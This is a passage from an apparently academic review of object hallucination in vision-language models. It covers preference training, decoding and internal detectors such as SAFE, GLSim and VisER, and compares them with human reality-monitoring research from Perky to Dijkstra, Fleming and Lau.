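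Researchers have therefore tried to improve the preference pairs used in training. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (2025) creates the rejected answers by inserting false content into the model's own responses. In *P²-DPO*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that existing pairs often have little to do with vision. They have the model generate pairs that target weaknesses in its perception, and report better results than methods that rely on human feedback.

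*Context Blindness in DPO* (Ko, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the largest reductions in hallucination. On Object HalBench, a captioning benchmark, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's responses containing a hallucination fell from 52.7% to 4.8%, compared with 51.3% for VCD. For Qwen2-VL-2B, it fell from 16.1% to 1.6%. Scores on three general benchmarks stayed level or rose, except that Qwen2-VL-2B lost 0.8 points on one. Existing methods achieved most of LLaVA-1.5-7B's improvement. Ordinary DPO on the same preference pairs reached 27.4%, and an earlier method that adds an accurate description of the image to the training input reached 5.9%.

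The new part rewards the model for preferring the grounded answer more strongly with that description than without it. Ko and colleagues found that ordinary DPO produced almost no such difference, and called this context blindness. But their test removes the description and keeps the image, so a model that already gets the information from the image would also show little difference. The test therefore measures sensitivity to helpful text, not visual grounding.

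Their main comparison doesn't include how many of the objects present the captions mention. Lee (2026), in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, measured this for four publicly released versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B with different preference training, on 500 MSCOCO images:

| Model | CHAIR<sub>i</sub>, % | Present objects mentioned, % | Kinds of object per caption | Words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 14.4 | 80.5 | 3.2 | 90 |
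| RLAIF-V | 3.4 | 68.4 | 2.2 | 93 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9 | 65.1 | 2.1 | 78 |
| CSR | 5.5 | 66.0 | 2.2 | 75 |
| HA-DPO | 12.1 | 76.2 | 2.8 | 84 |

All four trained models name fewer kinds of object than the original model, even though RLAIF-V writes slightly longer captions. To measure how much of the improvement came from naming fewer kinds of object, Lee made the original model stop earlier by adding a constant to the logit of the end-of-caption token. When it mentioned the same share of present objects as RLAIF-V, its CHAIR<sub>i</sub> was about 7.7%. Stopping early reproduced 61% of RLAIF-V's gain, leaving RLAIF-V 4.3 points ahead. It reproduced 77% of the gain for CHAIR-DPO and 86% for CSR. On a second set of 500 images, the shares for RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR were 58%, 61% and 74%. HA-DPO had no measurable advantage over stopping early.

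Lee made the three most changed models write longer captions, but this recovered only 2 to 9% of the lost recall. At least 94% of the added object mentions repeated a kind of object already in the caption. The original model had named nearly half of the objects that these models missed. Adding the extra objects that the original model named with the most confidence to the trained models' captions brought recall back to within a point of the original, but more than half of the additions were false.

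On POPE, RLAIF-V scored 3.4 to 5.6 points below the original model. Shifting the original model's answers to match each trained model's share of "yes" answers brought its accuracy within 0.8 points of that model's, so the training seems mainly to have changed the response bias on these questions. Preference training could improve encoding, weighting or both, and RLAIF-V's remaining advantage at equal recall suggests some real improvement. The rest of the effect looks like a change in how readily the model mentions objects. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trade-off without training. Across three models and six methods applied during generation, lower hallucination often came with lower recall, coverage or detail.

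### Checking objects from outside

A separate object detector can judge whether a fork is present without knowing what the caption says. Lee and Song use one in retrieval visual contrastive decoding (RVCD). The vision-language model first writes a draft caption, and the detector YOLO lists the objects it finds in the photograph. For each object in the draft, RVCD retrieves an AI-generated picture of that object alone on a white background. It then generates the caption again, running the model on the photograph and on every reference picture at each step. The new logits are

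$$(1 + \alpha n - \beta m)\,\ell_v \;-\; \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_{N_i} \;+\; \beta \sum_{j=1}^{m} \ell_{P_j}$$

where $\ell_v$ comes from the photograph, $\ell_{N_i}$ from the $n$ pictures of objects that YOLO did not find, and $\ell_{P_j}$ from the $m$ pictures of objects that it did. If the draft mentions a fork that YOLO can't find, subtracting the scores for the fork picture makes "fork" less likely. It also makes "table" less likely, because the fork picture evokes tables too. The last term, with $\beta = 0.1$ against $\alpha = 1$, partly restores such words when the detector has confirmed the object.

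Compared with greedy decoding, RVCD lowered CHAIR<sub>s</sub> from 22.1% to 11.3% in LLaVA-1.5, from 20.3% to 9.0% in MiniGPT-4 and from 23.9% to 10.0% in mPLUG-Owl2. BLEU, which measures overlap with human captions, fell by less than a point. The method takes about six times as long per token as greedy decoding. It also needs a reference picture for every object word, and Lee and Song made pictures only for the 80 kinds of object that CHAIR counts and for their synonyms.

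RVCD changes only the model's final output, not how the model encodes the photograph or how its layers weigh image and prior, so its accuracy depends on the detector. Without the restoring term, CHAIR<sub>s</sub> for LLaVA-1.5 was 12.4% with YOLO and 8.4% with the image labels in place of YOLO. When the researchers reversed the labels, so that real objects counted as false and false ones as real, CHAIR<sub>s</sub> rose to 30.2%, well above the rate with no check.

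## Can an unsupported object be detected inside the model?

RVCD needs a separate object detector to determine that a photograph contains no fork, but the vision-language model may already contain that information. When the model writes "fork" without support from the image, its activations or probabilities may differ from those it produces when it names an object that is present. A hallucination detector could use this difference to score each word. The usual measure of such a detector is again AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

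### How much the image adds to each word

Zhao and colleagues, who compared VCD with beam search, proposed a method of their own in the same paper. SAFE runs the model twice on the same text, once normally and once with the visual features set to zero. The score of a word $w$ at position $t$ is

$$\Delta_t(w) = \log p(w \mid v, x, y_{<t}) - \log p(w \mid \mathbf{0}, x, y_{<t})$$

This score is the pointwise mutual information from the analysis of contrastive decoding, now used as a measurement. A score near zero means the word was about as likely given the text alone as it was given both the text and the image.

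On 30 MSCOCO photographs, the average score fell from 0.39 in the first half of the caption to 0.07 in the second half for LLaVA-1.5-7B, and from 1.13 to 0.41 for Shikra-7B. For LLaVA-1.5, this means the image typically multiplied a word's probability by about 1.5 in the first half and 1.07 in the second. InstructBLIP's scores stayed near zero throughout, probably because of how the test removed the image. The model must use the image, since it answers most POPE questions correctly.

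The decline matches what Favero et al. and Ren et al. found in LLaVA models, but it does not mean that later words are wrong. Both runs receive the caption so far, which already contains information from the image. After "A bowl of broccoli stands on a dining table", the run without the image has a good description of the scene, so the image adds less information.

SAFE is a weak detector, with an AUC of 0.588 on 50 photographs. The entropy of the model's output had an AUC of 0.380 and the probability of its top word 0.401, but an AUC below 0.5 means that a signal ranks words in the wrong direction. Reversing these two signals gives 0.620 and 0.599, both slightly better than SAFE. This weakens Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that SAFE captures something that general uncertainty does not.

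In a test on 100 photographs, the score separated hallucinated objects from other words with an AUC of 0.574. Only 115 of the 9,397 words named hallucinated objects, and their average score was 0.185, against 0.211 for the rest. With so few cases, chance would typically move the AUC by about 0.03, so the signal is probably real but small. Among the 10% of words with the lowest scores, only 1.6% were hallucinated, so if all of them were flagged, about 98% of the flags would be false alarms. Averaging the scores over a whole caption did not identify captions with errors (AUC 0.464).

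Part of the weakness comes from the test, which seems to have included nearly every word of each caption. Words such as "of" count as grounded even though they need no image. The score also has the same flaw as the subtraction in VCD. In the earlier example of a table with a real fork and a sugar bowl that looks like a cup, the true word "fork" scores −0.36 and the false word "cup" scores 1.04.

### Comparing the word with the image tokens

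Other detectors look for the object among the image tokens. Park and Li (2025), in *GLSim*, combine two similarities. To check "fork", their method applies the logit lens to every image token and selects the $K$ tokens that give "fork" the highest probability. It then measures how closely their activations resemble those at the word "fork" in the caption. A second comparison uses the last token of the instruction, which comes after the image and can therefore summarise the scene. The score is

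$$s(o) = w \cos(h_{\text{last}}, h_o) + (1-w)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \cos(h_{v_i}, h_o)$$

where $h_o$ is the activation vector at the object word, $h_{\text{last}}$ the one at the end of the instruction, and $h_{v_i}$ those of the selected image tokens. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, $K$ is 32 of the 576 image tokens and $w$ is 0.6.

The two parts fail in different cases. In a picture of a birthday party with no table, the scene comparison rated "dining table" as plausible, but the selected image tokens did not resemble one. In a picture of a motorcycle, the image tokens of a leather seat supported the false object "handbag", which the scene comparison correctly rated as out of place.

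On 5,000 MSCOCO photographs, GLSim reached an AUC of 0.837 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, compared with 0.793 for the scene comparison alone and 0.788 for the image tokens alone. Internal Confidence, the highest probability that the logit lens gives the word at any image token in any layer, reached 0.729. SVAR, which sums the attention from the word to the image tokens, reached 0.747, and the model's own probability for the word reached 0.637.

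These results carry over only partly to other data and models. On Objects365, a dataset with 365 object categories, GLSim's AUC for LLaVA-1.5-7B fell to 0.726. On MSCOCO, the AUC was 0.761 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.732 for InternVL3-8B.

A fork fits a dining table whether or not one is there, so similarity to the scene can reward exactly the objects that models tend to invent. Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *VisER*, try to correct for this. They reduce the scene similarity when the logit lens finds little trace of the object in the image tokens. They also add a second score,

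$$VR(o) = \frac{S_{\text{img}}(o)}{S_{\text{img}}(o) + S_{\text{text}}(o)}$$

where $S_{\text{img}}$ is the object word's similarity to the image tokens and $S_{\text{text}}$ its similarity to the most closely related words already in the caption. A "fork" that resembles "plate" and "knife" more than anything in the image gets a low value.

On 500 MSCOCO photographs, VisER averaged 0.849 across LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-NeXT-7B, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, compared with 0.813 for GLSim. VisER also reached 0.825 for InternVL3-8B and 0.801 for Qwen2.5-VL on MSCOCO. On Pascal VOC, which has 20 kinds of object, it averaged 0.839.

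The researchers then replaced each image with a blank one while keeping the caption and its labels. A detector that only compared the caption with the image should fall to 0.5. VisER fell from 0.862 to 0.714 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 0.838 to 0.619 for LLaVA-1.5-13B, so some of its signal came from the caption alone.

Some methods rely less on the image tokens. *Instruction Lens Score* (2026) also applies the logit lens to the instruction's tokens, and *TruthLens* (2026) reads the probability of a designated special token when the model names an object.

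### Position in the caption

Hallucinated objects tend to appear late in a caption, which had already distorted comparisons of image attention. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore tested a detector that rates an object as more suspicious the later it first appears, without using the image or the model's activations. The table shows AUC on 5,000 MSCOCO photographs.

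| Model | Word's own probability | Internal Confidence | GLSim | SVAR | Position alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.724 | 0.786 | 0.835 | 0.811 | 0.834 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.722 | 0.748 | 0.828 | 0.814 | 0.832 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 0.811 | 0.881 | 0.863 | 0.887 | 0.885 |
| InternVL2-8B | 0.643 | 0.771 | 0.792 | 0.810 | 0.770 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.665 | 0.691 | 0.647 | 0.793 | 0.739 |
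| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.654 | 0.698 | 0.802 | 0.762 | 0.722 |

On average, position alone does as well as GLSim (0.797 and 0.795). For the three newer models at the bottom of the table, the best detector beats position by 0.04 to 0.08, but which detector is best varies by model. GLSim is the best for Gemma 4 and the worst for Qwen3-VL.

A detector's score might correlate with an object's position in the text by coincidence, so Chen and colleagues tested the effect of changing that position. They either replaced the sentences before the object with neutral ones of similar length, which changed its position little, or deleted them, which moved it much earlier. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, position accounted for about 67% of the resulting change in GLSim's score and 93% of the change in SVAR's. With a blank image, SVAR detected hallucinations almost as well as before, while Internal Confidence fell to chance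 and GLSim to just above it. GLSim therefore depends on both the image and the object's position.

When LLaVA-1.5-13B was asked to describe the smallest and least obvious objects first, hallucinations appeared earlier and SVAR's performance fell to nearly chance. VisER may share some of this weakness, because a longer caption offers more words that might resemble the object, which will tend to raise $S_{\text{text}}$. Its researchers did not compare VisER with position in the caption.

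The detectors also differ in which errors they find. Chen and colleagues classed an error as language-based if the model still predicted the false object when given its own caption with a blank image. Detectors that use activations or attention clearly outperformed those that use only the output probabilities on these errors, but had no consistent advantage on the remaining errors, which depended on the image. When the model mistakes an ambiguous shape for an object, the image tokens may contain convincing evidence of that object, which leads the detector to make the same mistake.

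Combining signals improves detection. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, a classifier trained on position and all seven detectors in the study reached an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.83 for position alone. Zohrabi and colleagues also combine signals in HaloProbe, which bases its estimate on position, repetition, attention and confidence.

### Probes for answers that ignore the image

The detectors described so far score single words. *Mirage Probes* tests whether a model's activations reveal when a whole answer did not depend on the image it was given. Asadi and colleagues' study of missing images had raised the possibility of such answers. If a model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image, the researchers labelled the answer with the image as mirage-like. If the model said without the image that it was uncertain or could not answer, they labelled the answer with the image as not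 mirage-like. They excluded all other cases.

Questions that produce mirages may differ in topic or style from those that don't, and a probe could learn those differences instead of detecting mirages. The researchers therefore used GPT-4o mini to reword each question four times. They kept a contrastive pair when one wording led to a mirage-like answer and another did not, so both answers concerned the same image and nearly the same question. This produced 164 examples from Ovis2.5-2B and 738 from Qwen3-VL-32B.

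The table shows the accuracy of linear probes trained on these pairs (chance is 50%). One kind of probe received only the activations from the run with the image. The other received the difference between the activations with and without the image. As a control, a simple text classifier received only the words of the answer.

| Model and benchmark | Words of the answer, % | Run with image, % | Difference between runs, % |
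|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B, VQA-RAD (radiology) | 61.9 | 75.0 | 97.4 |
| Ovis2.5-2B, MMMU-Pro | 57.7 | 65.0 | 90.8 |
| Ovis2.5-2B, MedXpertQA | 66.7 | 68.0 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, VQA-RAD (radiology) | 59.1 | 72.0 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, MMMU-Pro | 54.8 | 57.8 | 79.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, MedXpertQA | 45.5 | 57.2 | 76.2 |

The last column is partly circular because the label depends on how the model answered without the image, and this probe receives activations from that run. The probe may only be detecting that the model reported a missing image. The middle column is the fairer test because normally only the run with the image is available when a model answers a question. In that column, the probe beats the text classifier by 1 to 13 points.

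Even the labels are uncertain. A model may use the image and still give the answer that the text alone suggests, and the procedure would label that answer as mirage-like.

*Mirage Probes* suggests that such answers arise in two ways. The model may answer from the text alone, or it may form a false visual representation and answer from that. The main evidence is that the probes worked best on VQA-RAD, where GPT-5 mini judged that 98% of the questions with mirage-like answers could not be answered without an image, compared with 58% for MMMU-Pro and 50% for MedXpertQA. Ovis2.5-2B was also less likely to give the correct answer when given the text of a VQA-RAD question than when given an empty prompt, so the text seemed to offer little help.

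One of the paper's results fits this hypothesis poorly. If two mechanisms obscured the signal on the other benchmarks, separate probes for questions that need an image and questions that don't should have worked better, but they reached only 58 to 61%. The researchers respond that what a model can infer from a text differs from what a person can. That is plausible, but it leaves the hypothesis without a direct test. Nobody has shown that the supposed false representation resembles the activations produced by a real image, or that changing it changes the answer.

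### Readable information and used information

Like a successful probe, a successful detector shows that outside software can read the information from the model's states, but not that the model uses it. SAFE's score requires a second run without the image, which a model never performs during normal captioning, so nothing in the model makes that comparison. GLSim needs only one run, but its software compares activations from layers that the researchers selected on a validation set, and the network may have no component that makes the same comparison.

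To show that a model uses the information, an experiment would have to alter that information and observe whether the model stops naming the object. The tests of GLSim, VisER and Mirage Probes don't do this. Moreover, the model wrote every hallucinated word these detectors catch even though it had this information.

The model may still be able to use the information when asked directly about an object. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues took 2,495 hallucinated and 2,495 real objects from LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions and asked the model whether each was in the image. Its answers were 67.8% accurate, compared with 78.7% for VisER. The published figures imply that the model answered no for 39% of the hallucinated objects and 3% of the real ones, while VisER flagged 82% of the hallucinated objects and 25% of the real ones.

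Most of that gap arises because the VisER detector rejects objects much more often than the model does when questioned. VisER separates real from hallucinated objects only slightly better, with a $d'$ (the measure used for POPE above) of 1.60, compared with 1.54 for the model's answers. LLaVA-1.5-7B can therefore use a similar amount of information when it answers a direct question, although this information did not keep the false objects out of its captions. Asking directly also removes the preceding caption, which may have favoured the false word.

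Park and Li report a smaller gap on an unbalanced set, where GLSim scored 81.8% and the model's answers scored 79.5%. About 78% of the objects in LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions were real, so accepting every object would have scored nearly as well.

Developers can also use a detector to correct the model's output. Wang and colleagues use the logit lens to flag suspicious object words during generation, then apply their patch-masking test to decide which correction to make. This lets the signal read by the detector affect the caption, even if the original network did not use it.

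SAFE uses its own score to lower the probability of words that depend little on the image. On MMHal-Bench, it reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers containing a hallucination from 76% with beam search to 44%, although the benchmark's judge may favour SAFE's shorter answers. In captions, CHAIR<sub>s</sub> fell from 56.2% to 53.0%, but the captions were also 7% shorter, and hallucinations per 100 tokens barely changed (16.2 and 16.0). On POPE's adversarial questions, the published precision and recall imply that false "yes" answers rose from 9% to 17%.

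## What does reality monitoring theory require?

People seldom confuse a fork they saw on a table with one they only thought of, even though they have no outside detector such as GLSim or VisER to consult. Psychologists have studied this ability in memory since the 1980s, and neuroscientists now also study it in perception.

### Memories without labels

Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye used the term reality monitoring in 1981 for the processes that separate memories of perceived events from memories of self-generated ones. *The neural signature of reality‐monitoring* summarises the framework that grew out of their work, in which people infer a memory's source from its features because the memory carries no label stating it. Memories of perceived events tend to contain more sensory detail and more about the setting, while memories of imagined events contain more traces of the mental work that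 produced them. For example, someone who remembers the shine on a fork will probably conclude that they saw it, while someone who remembers working out where the forks should go will probably conclude that they only planned the table.

This inference fails when an imagined event has the features of a perceived one. In *Discriminating memories for actual and imagined taste experiences*, blindfolded people tasted four fruits and imagined the taste of four others, concentrating on either a few or many of each fruit's sensory qualities. A week later they sorted twelve fruit names into tasted, imagined and new. They were accurate about fruits they had imagined in little detail, but tended to remember those they had imagined in great detail as tasted.

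### Why seeing and imagining can be confused

A similar problem arises before anything reaches memory. *The Generative Adversarial Brain* (Gershman, 2019) calls this version reality testing, but most recent work calls it perceptual reality monitoring. *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?* (Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea, 2026) explains where the problem comes from with the example of a person who imagines turning a couch to see whether it will fit through a door.

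A brain that ran such simulations in a second system, separate from perception, would never confuse the two, but the second system would need its own copy of everything the first had learned about how objects look and move. Copying only the current picture would not be enough, because a picture alone doesn't show how the scene will change. Reusing the perceptual system avoids the duplication and makes the simulation as accurate as the person's experience allows. However, activity representing a couch in the doorway is then no longer enough to show that a couch is there.

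Brain scans and recordings from single neurons support this reuse, although the overlap is partial. Northwestern University's *Imagination is more than sensory replay* (2026) reports on a study that scanned eight people for more than 60 hours in total. When they imagined rich scenes or inner dialogue, their brain activity overlapped most with perception in later stages of processing, which represent meaning more than raw sensation.

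Dijkstra and colleagues consider two cues that might distinguish imagery from perception. Imagery usually contains less sensory detail, but some tasks require a detailed image. Imagery is also usually under voluntary control, but some images come to mind unbidden, and people also control their perception when they direct their attention. Because neither cue is always reliable, the researchers argue that the brain needs a flexible process that weighs several cues to reach a judgement. They suggest that circuits in the prefrontal cortex may do this, but present it as a question for future research.

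### Perky's hidden pictures

In 1910 Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to imagine objects at a certain spot on a wall while a hidden lantern projected pictures of the same objects onto it. According to *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination* (Dijkstra and Fleming, 2023), none of them noticed the pictures. The traditional interpretation of this Perky effect is source confusion, meaning that people saw the pictures but mistook them for their own imagery. Attempts to replicate it had mixed results. One reason, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is it real or imagined?* (2023), is that people in repeated trials work out what the researchers are testing and adjust their answers.

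Reeves (2026), in *Imagery*, reviews evidence for a different interpretation, that imagery makes real things harder to see. Sydney Segal and her colleagues showed a stimulus on half of their trials and measured $d'$, the sensitivity measure used above for POPE. In one experiment, imagery lowered $d'$ from 2.74 to 1.70 but had little effect on the response criterion, which is how much evidence a person needs before answering "yes". Under this interpretation, people fail to detect the picture, so they aren't making a mistake about where it came from.

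Other findings are also hard to explain as source confusion. Mental images that nobody would confuse with the target can still make it harder to see, and people with very vivid imagery show slightly smaller effects than those with moderate imagery. Distraction doesn't explain the results either, because the loss of sensitivity lasted four to five seconds after people had cleared the image from their minds and disappeared when they imagined the object behind the target instead of on top of it. Reeves proposes that a matching image strengthens the signal from a stimulus, but that every image also adds noise in proportion to that signal. Imagery would then help people detect weak stimuli and hinder them with strong ones.

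### The reality threshold

Dijkstra and Fleming designed a version of Perky's experiment with only one critical trial per person, so that nobody could learn to expect a real stimulus. Participants looked at flickering noise on a screen, imagined a striped pattern tilted to the left or right, and rated the vividness of their image from 1 to 5. On the tenth trial, a faint real pattern gradually appeared, with either the imagined tilt or the opposite one. After rating vividness as usual, participants said whether that last trial had contained a real pattern or only noise.

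The researchers compared three models. Let $X$ be the strength of the signal from the screen, $V$ the strength of the imagined signal and $\alpha$ a weight. In each model, a person answers "real" if the signal in the second column exceeds a threshold.

| Model | Signal for judging reality | Signal for rating vividness | Prediction when the tilts match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sources | $X$ | $V$ | No change in "real" answers |
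| Perky effect | $\alpha X - V$ | $V$ | Fewer "real" answers |
| Mixed sources | $V + \alpha X$ | $V + \alpha X$ | More "real" answers, with higher vividness |

In the Perky model, when a signal matches what the person intends to imagine, the brain treats it as its own product and discounts it. In the mixing model, the imagined and perceived signals add up to a single experience, and only their total strength matters.

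Of the 272 participants in the final sample, 41% answered "real" when the tilts matched and 25% when they did not. Among those with matching tilts, people who answered "real" rated their imagery as more vivid (3.12 compared with 2.16). The mixing model predicts this result. The researchers then ran the experiment without showing a pattern, to make sure that people had not rated the vividness of the real pattern by mistake. Of 339 participants, 40 still reported a real pattern with the tilt they had imagined, and they rated their imagery on that trial as more vivid than the others did (2.80 compared with 2.29).

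There is good evidence that people can mistake vivid imagery for sight, but weaker evidence that the imagined and perceived signals are added together. In the first experiment, the researchers excluded 36 people who reported the wrong tilt. When the imagined and real tilts differed, this removed anyone who mistook their imagery for a real pattern, but when the tilts matched, the same mistake counted as a "real" answer. If 25% of people detect the real pattern and 12%, the rate in the second experiment, independently mistake their imagery for one, then $1 - 0.75 \times 0.88 = 34\%$ would answer "real" even if the signals were not added together. The observed 41% is higher, but the difference is within sampling error.

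With the settings the researchers chose, the model's predictions also match the data only in direction. They set the threshold equal to the average strength of imagery, which implies that about half of the participants would report a pattern when there was none, but 12% did. People's actual thresholds are presumably much higher and may vary with circumstances. Dijkstra and Fleming suggest that Perky's participants, who rarely encountered projected images, had little reason to suspect that one was present and so needed a stronger signal to judge something real.

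Reeves's theory could explain part of the first experiment, because a matching image should help people detect a faint pattern. It explains less well why more vivid imagery went with more "real" answers when there was nothing to detect.

### Confidence and brain signals

If people knew that imagery made them more likely to report a pattern, they could compensate by being less confident in those reports. *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality* (Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming, 2024) tested whether they do, in two experiments with 102 and 111 people. This time the participants knew that real patterns would appear on half the trials, and they rated their confidence after every answer.

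In the second experiment, imagining the same pattern left $d'$ almost unchanged (1.72 without imagery and 1.75 with it) but lowered the criterion from 0.35 to 0.23. An observer with these average values would report 74% of the real patterns instead of 70%, and would report a pattern on 13% of the empty trials instead of 11%. This is a small shift towards "yes", of the same form as the one VCD causes on POPE.

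People did not lower their confidence to account for this bias. In the second experiment, they were slightly more confident in their "yes" answers when they imagined the same pattern. The difference was not significant in the first experiment, but a statistical model of the confidence ratings indicated that people were unaware of the bias in both. Dijkstra and colleagues infer that the error arises in perception and not in the decision. This inference is somewhat too strong, because a decision bias that people don't notice at the time could shift their confidence in the same way.

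When the researchers asked afterwards, people recognised the effect. Their average rating was 68 on a scale where 50 meant no influence and 100 meant that imagery had made them much more likely to report a pattern. But these ratings did not correlate significantly with how biased each person had been ($r = 0.12$). People can therefore know that their imagination influences their reports without being able to identify which ones.

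In 2025 Dijkstra and colleagues published a brain-imaging study in the journal *Neuron*. According to Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality*, people in a scanner imagined striped patterns while looking for faint real ones. Activity in the fusiform gyrus, a visual region near the temples, predicted whether they judged a pattern to be real, even when they had only imagined it. The researchers think this activity combines perception and imagery, and that another region, the anterior insula, compares it with a threshold.

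The 2023 paper had already linked the anterior insula to such judgements. In scans of 35 people, activity there and in two frontal areas varied with both the vividness of imagined objects and the visibility of seen ones. The activity patterns were similar enough for a classifier to transfer between imagery and perception, but it was only 52 to 53% accurate, where chance is 50%.

All of this evidence is correlational. Dijkstra told Scientific American that showing causation would require stimulating the fusiform gyrus and testing whether things then seem more or less real, which is technically very difficult. Fleming and Dijkstra write in *A neuronal basis for mental imagery* that it is still unknown how the brain solves the problem.

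### Lau's theory of consciousness

According to the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau's perceptual reality monitoring theory, conscious perception depends on a higher-order process judging that sensory signals reflect the world. Michel's *The perceptual reality monitoring theory* starts from the fact that neurons representing a face or a line also fire when no face or line is present. The firing may be random, or it may reflect something held in memory or an expectation of what is about to appear. A person who believed every such signal would constantly be wrong, so the theory proposes a mechanism between perception and belief, called the discriminator.

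The discriminator probably combines several cues. The most important may be how far a signal rises above the usual noise level. Others are whether the signal changes with the person's intentions and how predictable it is. The discriminator outputs a pointer, which works like a memory address in a computer, and a classification of the signal stored there. If the activity at address 101 represents a fork, the output amounts to "101 reflects the world as it is right now" or "101 is internally generated". The pointer lets the belief-forming system find the representation of the fork, so the discriminator doesn't have to duplicate it.

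A positive verdict creates a strong disposition to believe that a fork is there. This disposition persists even if the person knows there is no fork, as happens with visual illusions. In Lau's theory, a signal that receives a positive verdict is conscious, while one that the discriminator misses may still guide behaviour unconsciously.

Michel cites several findings that fit the theory but don't show that a discriminator exists. When researchers added noise to people's visual cortex, accuracy on a visual task fell but confidence rose, as one would expect if the discriminator had not adjusted to the higher noise level. When a contact lens holds an image still on the retina, the image usually fades from awareness. A discriminator might reject such a signal as internal because objects in the world don't normally follow a person's eye movements.

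Phillips and Brown, reviewing Lau's 2022 book *In Consciousness We Trust*, call the theory a promising sketch that leaves much unspecified. Lau says little about how the mechanism computes its output, or whether it evaluates single neurons, groups of neurons or whole stages of processing. Phillips and Brown also ask how animals without a prefrontal cortex deal with noise, since their sensory systems are presumably just as noisy. If these animals filter noise in some other way, the theory would have to explain whether that process also produces consciousness.

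### Gershman's discriminator

The term "discriminator" comes from generative adversarial networks, a type of AI system in which two networks train against each other. A generator produces artificial samples, such as pictures of faces, and a discriminator receives both these and real samples and tries to tell them apart. Each network improves by exploiting the other's weaknesses. If real and generated samples are equally common, the best possible discriminator gives a sample $s$ the following probability of being real:

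$$D(s) = \frac{p_{\text{real}}(s)}{p_{\text{real}}(s) + p_{\text{gen}}(s)}$$

Here $p_{\text{real}}$ and $p_{\text{gen}}$ are the probabilities that the world and the generator produce that sample. When the generator produces every sample as often as the world does, $D$ is always one half and the discriminator does no better than chance. No monitor can tell two sources apart if its inputs do not differ between them.

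Gershman proposes that the visual system acts as a generator and that people experience whatever a discriminator elsewhere in the brain accepts as real. When people look at patterned wallpaper, for example, they seem to see the pattern clearly even at the edge of their vision, where the eye provides little detail. They are just as sure that the pattern continues behind their heads, but they don't seem to see it there, so strength of belief can't explain why something looks real. Gershman proposes instead that the brain's simulation of the visible wall is good enough to pass the discriminator, while its simulation of the wall behind them is not. He describes these implications as highly speculative.

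The comparison with adversarial networks is limited. The discriminator in such a network learns from samples labeled by source, and its output is used to improve the generator. Developers often discard the discriminator after training, but one in the brain would have to keep working and influence what the person believes at that moment.

### Reliability, source and vividness

The accounts differ in what the monitor judges. For Johnson and Raye, it judges the source of a memory, and for Gershman, it judges whether content is real or simulated. Lau's discriminator mainly judges whether a signal is a reliable guide to the world at present. These judgements usually agree, but they do not always. A blurred glimpse of a fork in a dark room comes from outside but is unreliable, while an expectation that a fork will be on the table comes from inside but may be correct. Random firing in the visual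 cortex is also internal, although nobody has imagined anything. The two sample verdicts in Michel's chapter cover both reliability ("reflects the world") and source ("internally generated").

Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues adopted the reliability version in their 2023 report *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, which derives 14 indicator properties for assessing AI systems from scientific theories of consciousness. One indicator, based on Lau's theory, is metacognitive monitoring, in which a system monitors its own states to distinguish reliable perceptual representations from noise. Another requires a general system for forming beliefs and choosing actions that has a strong disposition to update its beliefs according to the monitor's output. A system could meet the first indicator by discarding blurred images, without separating what it saw from what it generated.

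Researchers also disagree about which signal the monitor uses. In Fleming's view the main cue is the vividness of the experience, whereas Lau's theory proposes a dedicated signal for reality. *How does your brain know what's real?* (Ekhlasi, Olsson and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that brings together supporters of rival theories to test these alternatives. Using two existing sets of brain scans, the researchers looked for regions whose activity differs between seeing and imagining regardless of the object. They found candidates in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, the dorsal parietal cortex and the left ventral occipital cortex. The work is so far a conference abstract, and the researchers present the result as a basis for testing whether a dedicated signal exists.

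### Five working conditions

The following conditions for a reality monitor are this reference's interpretation of these accounts, and no single source lists them. They focus on where content came from rather than on reliability in general, because the question in object hallucination is whether the word "fork" came from the image or from the language prior.

1. The system can confuse perceived and generated content. The problem that Dijkstra and colleagues describe arises only because both use the same machinery. A system that kept them fully apart would have no need of a monitor.

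2. Some internal state varies with the source. It may be the strength of a signal, its detail, a trace of the process that generated it, or a dedicated marker. It need not be a perfect guide, since human judgements also fail when imagery is vivid, but there must be some difference to detect.

3. A process within the system reads that state. A researcher who decodes vividness from a brain scan has tested only the second condition. The third requires that another part of the same brain or network responds to the state.

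4. The resulting verdict governs what the system takes as seen. In people, it affects what they report and believe about the object in front of them. The participants who knew afterwards that imagery had influenced their answers had a correct general belief, but it had not corrected the individual answers.

5. The process works without labels in the prompt. If the input states which content came from an image and which the system wrote itself, a correct answer may only repeat that statement.

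The fifth condition goes furthest beyond the psychological literature. It excludes only information about the source that somebody else supplies. People usually know that they are trying to imagine something, and several theories count that knowledge as a legitimate cue. The fifth condition doesn't exclude this cue, which comes from within and so falls under the second condition.

The third and fourth conditions are causal, so testing them requires changing the internal state and checking whether the system's judgement about the source changes. By this standard the human evidence is incomplete too, because nobody has done the stimulation experiment on the fusiform gyrus. Researchers can make such changes far more easily in an open AI model, and some have begun to test whether models can distinguish their visual input from what they generated.

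### Monitoring without consciousness

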